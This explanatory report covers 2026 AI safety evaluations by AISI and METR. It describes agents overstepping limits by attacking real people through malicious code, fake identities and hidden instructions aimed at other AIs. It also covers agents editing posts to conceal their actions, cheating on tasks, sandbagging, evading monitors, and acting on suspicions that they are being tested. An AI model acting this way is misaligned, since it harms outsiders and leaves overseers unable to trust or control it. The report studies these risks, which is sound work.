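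Building a real computer environment for every scenario would be slow, and unsafe when the test involves dangerous behaviour, so AISI often uses Petri, a free tool from Anthropic. In Petri, a second model called the auditor makes up everything the agent encounters. When the agent types a command, the auditor writes the output a real computer might have returned. The agent can't harm anyone, because none of its commands actually run. But the auditor makes mistakes, and an agent that notices one may realise its surroundings are fake.

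### Would a model sabotage safety research?

In November 2025 AISI published findings from its alignment evaluations of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Alignment evaluations test whether a model does what its developers and users intend. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* updated the method in April 2026. Developers use models in their own safety work, so a model that secretly spoiled an experiment could make itself or its successors look safer than they are.

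One part of the April test measured whether a model would continue sabotage already under way. The agent received a record of work, presented as its own, in which the sabotage had begun. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of these cases, and the other models did so in 0% to 4%. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its written reasoning did not match what it then did.

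Continuing sabotage is weaker evidence of a bad disposition than starting it, because language models tend to follow the pattern of the text they are given. AISI also measured whether the models could tell that they had not written the earlier steps, since a model that noticed this might suspect a test. It warned that such suspicions may have kept the sabotage rates artificially low.

In November 2026 OpenAI found a related problem in its model GPT-6 Astra. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model underperformed without saying so on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Holding back does less damage than falsifying results, but it is harder to prove because the developer needs to know how well the model could have done.

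### The accident of 25 to 28 July

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. This was a capability test, not set up to study the agents' conduct. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of the runs an agent took action on the live internet that went beyond its task and targeted real people and organisations.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

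That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

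The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It left hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them, a kind of attack the American centre had studied as agent hijacking. One agent posted public offers to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts it had left behind and used them.

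None of the serious attempts worked. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that some other actions had limited effects, but found no evidence of real-world harm. That finding does not count the time and trust that the maintainer and others lost dealing with people who did not exist. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on someone being careful.

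AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents during the test, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

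### What allowed it to happen

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. They did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters, known as cyber classifiers. Neither choice was unusual in cyber testing at the time, but because of them the accident is poor evidence of what the same models would do for an ordinary customer.

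The instructions also had a gap. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. AISI wrote that instructions about internet use had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It had assumed the models would know, as a human security tester would without being told, that a contract to attack one network does not permit tricking a stranger.

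AISI had also configured the task wrongly in several runs, so the agent believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The error may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods. It can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The unsolvable test in which an agent tried to get into AISI's own systems had been a warning. AISI had described that test on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. Both cases involved a faulty task and open internet access. AISI says it was too slow to reconsider whether increasingly capable agents should have internet access at all.

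AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. A second outside tester disclosed further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That summer and autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google also reported that their agents had acted against outside systems. The most prominent incident involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

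AISI wrote that uncovering this kind of behaviour in a controlled evaluation is its purpose. It deserves credit for its openness, but "controlled" overstates how the test was run, since strangers received malicious files and nobody was watching. The accident did produce evidence that a planned behaviour test could not, because no responsible tester would let an agent attack real people to see whether it would.

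### The pause and the new safeguards

After the accident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most testing that week. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency, supported this work.

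AISI had promised three changes before it would restart the riskiest tests, and reported that it had made all three:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. In the August report it had said that staff would have to justify giving an agent access, where they had previously granted it by default in cyber tests.
- It introduced monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
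- It reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. The plan included checks that an agent can solve each task in the intended way, and limits on the damage if the agent oversteps.

Live monitoring would probably have made the most difference in July. A monitor that caught the first fake account could have ended the episode before anyone outside received a message. Restricting internet access is more reliable because it removes the agent's means of contacting outsiders. But an agent that can't download a tool may fail at a task that a criminal's agent would complete, so AISI's future cyber results may be somewhat lower for this reason alone.

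The pause lasted about two months, and its last days overlapped with the White House's request to keep new models from AISI. The pause and the request together probably help explain the lack of new cyber capability assessments that autumn.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

AISI turned the accident into a behaviour test that it could run safely. The first model it tested was GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI released it publicly, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

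They had a language model write 100 scenarios, each a difficult cyber challenge on a simulated network. Most begin with long notes, written as if by the agent, on what it has already tried without success. In one, the agent has spent more than 19 hours trying to read a file on a server that accepts software updates. The notes list possible next steps, none of which involves attacking anyone outside the network. Internet access appears to be on by accident.

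The auditor model in Petri then simulated the network, the internet and the people the agent contacted, for up to 200 turns. The researchers ran each scenario five times with the cyber classifiers off. They used language models to grade the transcripts, after refining the grading instructions and checking the grades against human judgement.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. In a typical case, Astra decided that part of the target's software came from a public project, wrote malicious code for that project, created an account under a false identity and asked the maintainer to accept the code. Sometimes it submitted harmless contributions first to win trust. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to open an account, so the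 rates might have been higher with more time.

Astra often reasoned about whether the attack was allowed. In some runs it argued that the attack would be harmless, and in others that nobody had forbidden it or that no other option was left. It sometimes attacked even after concluding that the target was out of scope.

In the ten scenarios that most often led to overstepping, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. With no human there to answer, the software replied each time with a standard message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking first is better than not asking, and the test doesn't show what Astra would have done if a person had said no. However, companies do leave agents to run unattended, and automatically answering every question with "proceed"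 is an ordinary way to do it.

Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to four of 49 when the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the same ten scenarios. Much of the overstepping therefore depended on vague limits, which an operator can fix by stating them clearly. But an agent that ignores an explicit limit in 8% of difficult cases still needs other safeguards.

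OpenAI's own alignment evaluations were more favourable, finding Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI used many kinds of test, while AISI studied one kind of situation, chosen because it had led to trouble before. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also noted that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

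AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and removed filters that would probably have stopped much of it, so the 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative because all of them faced the same kind of scenarios under the same conditions, though differences between them could partly reflect how well each one detected the simulation.

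### Why Mythos 5 attacked

During the accident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the model had good reason to believe that, its conduct would look like an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether it had good reason.

The researchers returned to the transcript of the attack on the open-source project, at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the agent's own summary of its earlier steps, replacing misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from each edited summary in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked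 it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was doing the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs.

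The model could therefore give the right answer when asked but often failed to act on it while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without detailed knowledge of how Anthropic had trained the model. The experiment put the warnings in the agent's own notes. A real operator would normally put them in the instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

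The researchers also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same kind of file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The model also argued, circularly, that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger.

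Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded completed tasks so strongly that the model learned to reach whatever conclusion let it finish. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain these errors, because Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers knew the maintainer was real, so they may have noticed bad arguments for the wrong answer more readily than bad arguments for the right one. This bias would not explain the differences between models, because the researchers applied the same list to all of them.

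Like Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

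AISI depended on the developers for this work. It had full access to the written reasoning of every model it analysed, access it had lacked for two OpenAI models in its July study of cheating. It shared findings with Anthropic, which published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. AISI, one of METR's donors, is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

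### Eight models in the same simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the 100 simulated scenarios on eight models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
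| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Astra's rate here is 32%, compared with 29% in September, a difference too small to matter. Some of the low rates are less reassuring given why the models stopped. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, mainly because it ran into obstacles such as difficulty opening an account, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of room for its lengthy reasoning before the test ended, so its 8% rate is probably too low.

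Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs, but it took out-of-scope actions of any kind in only 21% of its real runs in July. The simulation gives the agent a task it has already spent hours failing to complete, while most of the July runs went as AISI intended. The 60% figure is therefore best read as the rate for an agent that is already stuck.

### When a model suspects a test

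Two suspicions can distort these results. A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated, and so that an attack would hurt nobody, may overstep more than it would in real use and so look worse than it is. If it suspects instead that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than it otherwise would and look safer than it is. Researchers usually call the second suspicion evaluation awareness.

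GPT-6 Astra shows the first problem. In 89% of its runs in the October study, it stated that the results of its commands were made up, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. It was often right, and AISI accepts that this may have driven some of its attacks. But Astra also found faults that did not exist. In one run, it miscounted a file's 64-character fingerprint as 63 characters and decided that the fingerprint was fake. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

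The newer Anthropic models raise the second problem. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Its successors considered this much more often and overstepped far less. Anthropic may have trained them better, or they may have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement. AISI's researchers do not rule out better training, but they think their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

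By December the problem had grown. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model would overstep in 30% of runs when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, testers would measure a rate of only 1.2%. In 300 runs, there would be about 12 in which the model didn't suspect a test, and testers would have to rely almost entirely on those to learn how it behaves unobserved.

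The 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it believes it is unobserved, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published principles for Claude. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls it evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic has reported how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test but hardly anything about how the suspicion changes its behaviour. Anthropic did use readings of the model's internal activity to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse.

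One way to find out is to change only what the model is told about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, told it in one added line that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative. A drop as large as Fable 5.2's is still a reason to doubt tests that find no misbehaviour when the model can recognise that it is being tested.

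Evaluators also try to make their tests harder to recognise. An early version of AISI's simulation, whose results went into OpenAI's system card for Astra, had more visible faults. AISI then gave the auditor model tools for details it tended to get wrong, such as file fingerprints, and told it to redo any output that the agent had recognised as false. This work will probably have to continue, because more capable models can notice smaller mistakes. Even a real test environment may contain clues to what it is. In April 2026 an agent in a sandbox on AISI's research platform worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite AISI's countermeasures.

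AISI also measures the suspicion and reports it beside the result. It searches the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, and afterwards asks the model what the test was for. The two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 2% of runs while working, but named it as a purpose in 45% of its answers when asked. The question may have suggested the idea, or the model may have suspected an evaluation without writing it down. AISI sometimes sets results aside when the suspicion is too common, and it left Astra out of its main analysis of the July transcript for this reason.

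Bad test results remain more informative than good ones when a model thinks it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count overstepping as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. An agent willing to attack targets it thinks are simulated will sometimes mistake real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. OpenAI has found the same belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

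A good test result can no longer establish that a model is safe, so AISI's researchers put more weight on safeguards that work whatever the model intends, such as sandboxes and monitoring. AISI's December post says that models are also becoming harder to monitor.

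## METR's 2026 risk assessment of agents used inside four AI companies

AISI and the American centre mostly test models that a developer has released or is about to release. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for some time as an agent to write code and run experiments on the company's computers. In early 2026 METR studied this internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether agents could keep running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop them.

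### Why testing before release is not enough

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a test just before release can protect customers but comes too late to prevent anything the model has already done inside the company. METR urged developers to monitor their internal agents better, publish their policies for managing the risks of internal use, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection.

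Testing only the model also leaves out the company's procedures. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on these procedures as on the model. For example, the company's monitoring may not cover every agent, or its staff may respond badly to a warning. An outside tester who receives only the finished model can't check either. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it has been preparing to place its own evaluators inside companies, but the argument is sound.

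AI companies are also an obvious place for an agent to misuse resources. They hold vast amounts of computing power and their systems are vulnerable to sabotage, as *Landmark new METR report* (2026) by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours points out. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from a policy institute, describes three regulatory frameworks that require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. 80,000 Hours therefore oversimplifies when it claims that transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union cover models only once they go on sale. Developers write these risk reports themselves, and according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, no US federal framework requires them to let an independent body assess the risks.

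### How the assessment worked

METR had planned something of this kind for months. In METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it proposed regular assessments of whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its most advanced systems. The first was a pilot. METR describes the procedure in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026):

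1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning.
2. Each company gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored agents, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a joint public report on all four companies and published it on 19 May 2026.

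The findings cover the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it did not have to wait for a product launch and can repeat the assessment at regular intervals. The agents' written reasoning was valuable because it can show why an agent did something.

### What the companies could and could not control

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice one week before the planned publication date. After reading their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. This gave METR more independence than it had under some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

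Each company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions, though they did remove a number of interesting supporting details without any note to readers.

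A company could also make a "silent exit", withdrawing without METR telling the public. It could do this for any reason, including disliking METR's findings, until it approved the release of any of its non-public information.

METR chose to make some further concessions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.

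### Means: what the agents could do

METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents are capable of. METR assessed these using six benchmarks (four of them its own), eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. According to METR's progress report for March to June, its challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

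Agents did well where they could easily check their progress. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some of its tasks that would take a person weeks.

They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. In one example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four attempts. A METR researcher also drew up 32 strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective and half ineffective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. A test with only 32 strategies could miss a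 modest ability, but the result suggests that the models couldn't reliably judge which strategies would work.

This mixture matters because starting something and keeping it hidden require different skills. METR judged that agents could get about as much computing power as the employee they worked for, use it to run more agents, and avoid that employee's casual attention. To stay hidden for weeks, they would also have to avoid any serious mistake that might prompt an investigation.

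### Motive: whether they would try

METR's evidence of motive comes mostly from cases of cheating. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. In another case, an agent told to speed up a program disabled the timer instead.

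METR charted incidents like these by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed and how much it did to conceal its actions. It gathered them from developers' published reports, private reports from the companies, and its own tests. METR also considered what the companies' training rewarded. If an agent cheats during training and the scoring program accepts the result, training strengthens the cheating.

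The case closest to a rogue deployment was small. Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that METR's task provided, but the account had run out of credit. The agent reasoned that the scoring program would check only its results, so it found and used another AI model that someone was offering free online. It got around a shortage of computing resources without permission to finish its task.

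The desire to finish a task is a weaker motive than the desire to seize power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task has little use for it afterwards, so this motive makes a brief rogue deployment more plausible than a lasting one. METR gave little weight to standard tests of models' inclinations or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. AISI's later work on evaluation awareness supports that caution.

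Developers usually report much lower rates of cheating on ordinary work, because agents cheat most when a task is very hard or impossible. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model. But a company's own research includes many hard problems, so cheating on difficult tasks is relevant to its internal use of agents.

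### Opportunity: whether they could succeed

Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards. Agents often worked with the same permissions as the employees who used them, which saved time but gave the agents wide access. Companies used AI models to monitor agents and report suspicious behaviour. The monitors caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and METR found that they could be disabled or fooled.

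The most direct evidence comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its monitoring and security. Rein took the place of a misbehaving AI model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic fixed at least one of the faults within a day. However, Rein planned the attacks in private, and the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered Rein's notes and brainstorming.

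A current AI model would have found it much harder to plan in private. METR concluded that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably notice a plan to do harm. METR had several reasons for this view:

- The companies gave it information about how their models were built. It showed that the most capable model at each company could not carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down.
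- METR measured how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning.
- The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look understandable.

METR could run the benchmarks itself, but for the other two it had to rely on what the companies told it. It also studied how misleading written reasoning can be, a problem AISI later found in its July study of cheating.

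Rein's test covered only Anthropic and began as a separate project that an Anthropic employee had proposed. No other company in the pilot had let an outsider test its monitoring in this way, so the test doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than the others'. In October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and an employee of the non-profit Redwood Research published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI. They also found several new vulnerabilities.

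### What METR concluded

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they did not have the means to make it highly robust (able to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down).

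METR judged that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. These limits apply only if the company notices something and takes it seriously. A small deployment that nobody is looking for could last longer.

Rein estimated that a badly misaligned model at Anthropic would probably get caught within days, or weeks at most, if it tried to achieve anything substantial, because each further action is another chance to get caught. If the company had a 20% chance of catching an agent on any given day, for example, the agent would have only about a 21% chance of going undetected for a week. It might do some damage to the company's systems in that time, but staff could probably find and undo most of it.

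80,000 Hours describes the conclusion more strongly than METR does. It writes that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity, and presents the rogue deployment as a way for them to pursue their own goals. METR wrote that models "plausibly" had all three, and its evidence of motive mostly concerns agents trying to complete tasks people had given them. METR did expect the danger to grow, writing that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months.

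### Weaknesses of the design

Companies had the right to leave the assessment without public disclosure, which may have affected which ones appear in the report. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because of an embarrassing finding. Missing companies would not weaken the finding that agents could start a small rogue deployment, because that finding rests on the companies that stayed. Missing companies matter more for the reassuring finding that agents could not keep such a deployment running, since companies with poor safeguards have the most reason to leave or never join.

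The report doesn't cover xAI or the Chinese developers, so it can't show that the rest of the industry is equally safe. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's parameters, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

Readers also have to trust METR's judgement about the missing information, since a detail that METR considered unimportant might have led another expert to a different conclusion. METR found that monitoring varied in quality, but because the report doesn't compare the four companies, readers can't tell which one most needs to improve. A company with weak monitoring therefore faces less public pressure than it would if METR had named it.

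METR assessed the agents over a one-month window, which soon became out of date. It published the report nine weeks after the window closed. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as reporting on METR's November results suggested, they grew by about half in those nine weeks and about fivefold between the window's close and early December. METR's reassuring finding depends on the agents' poor judgement and stealth, which time horizons hardly measure, so this growth does not mean that a rogue deployment would be five times harder to stop. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that models still did badly on tasks that need judgement.

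There is now less reason to assume that agents are bad at hiding what they do. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and it advised companies to protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems. METR's statement about agents' limits in March is therefore not a safe guide to their abilities in December.

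### Why METR accepted these terms, and how others reacted

METR says it made these concessions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Participation was voluntary, and there was no established procedure. Letting companies leave silently made it less risky for them to agree to a first attempt. METR acknowledges that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability", but it stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot an excellent step towards a method that other assessors could use.

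The terms also slowed the work. In the forum post *Total research transparency would be nice*, one of the people who ran the exercise complains that outside evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the two METR researchers who led the exercise, explains why those limits matter. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so other experts need to see the evidence and debate it. Cotra, who was not writing on METR's behalf, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies when nobody has agreed on what a safe company would have to prove.

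Outside readers disagreed about how much the pilot achieved. 80,000 Hours praised the four companies for helping to work out how to assess these risks before they became serious. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* presents the pilot as a model for what Congress should require. A commenter on METR's summary was less impressed, and wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

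The harshest criticism came in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies and compared them to bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

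Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't make its supervisors leave. The point about size is weaker than it was, because METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly five times its latest reported annual revenue. Even with more money, the people who know enough to assess these companies often know the people who work there.

### The procedure METR now proposes

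METR has since published a proposal for regular assessments, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In it, METR replaces means, motive and opportunity with three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents show about its models, and whether its training may be hiding evidence of worse problems.
- **Control:** whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught.
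- **AI R&D acceleration:** how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress towards more capable models.

The question about training addresses a gap in the pilot's evidence. A developer that finds its model cheating may train it until the cheating disappears from tests, but the model may only have learned to avoid the behaviour that those tests detect. An assessor who sees only the finished model can't easily tell whether this has happened. The third subject is the pace of progress, which matters because assessments go out of date sooner when models improve faster. METR asked about it in the pilot too, but it now gets its own analysis.

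Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the pilot, METR mostly had to know what to ask for, whereas its staff working inside the company can come across things that nobody thought to mention. But working alongside Anthropic's employees may strengthen the ties that worry Gyges.

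Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's published conclusions but can still require METR to remove sensitive information. By contrast, METR's lighter review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, though the company did not do so.

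The new terms also let METR tell readers whether a company has removed anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR used this right in its November assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic. It reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

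## METR's checks on Anthropic's account of its own risks

METR wrote its own account of the danger in the four-company assessment. It also checks developers' risk reports, which are published arguments about how dangerous a developer's models are and why the risk is acceptable. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Two of these reviews cover whether AI could take over or greatly speed up research, including the research that produces new AI models. METR published the second in November 2026, together with its own measurement of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

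### How a review works

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case as a series of claims, each with supporting evidence. The first claim about misaligned models is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern how far safeguards would limit the harm from such models. The report also lists the argument's limitations and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

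An outside reviewer reads the public text and some material withheld from the public, then judges whether the evidence supports each claim. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it planned to remove. METR (2026) also saw an unredacted report when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage. Jurkovic and colleagues, however, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could test its reasoning but not check the underlying records.

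METR's reviews depend on its agreements with Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request an outside review of a risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### The argument in February 2026

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so was not close to automating AI R&D. Anthropic treated AI R&D, the field it knew best, as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the risk in those fields was low too.

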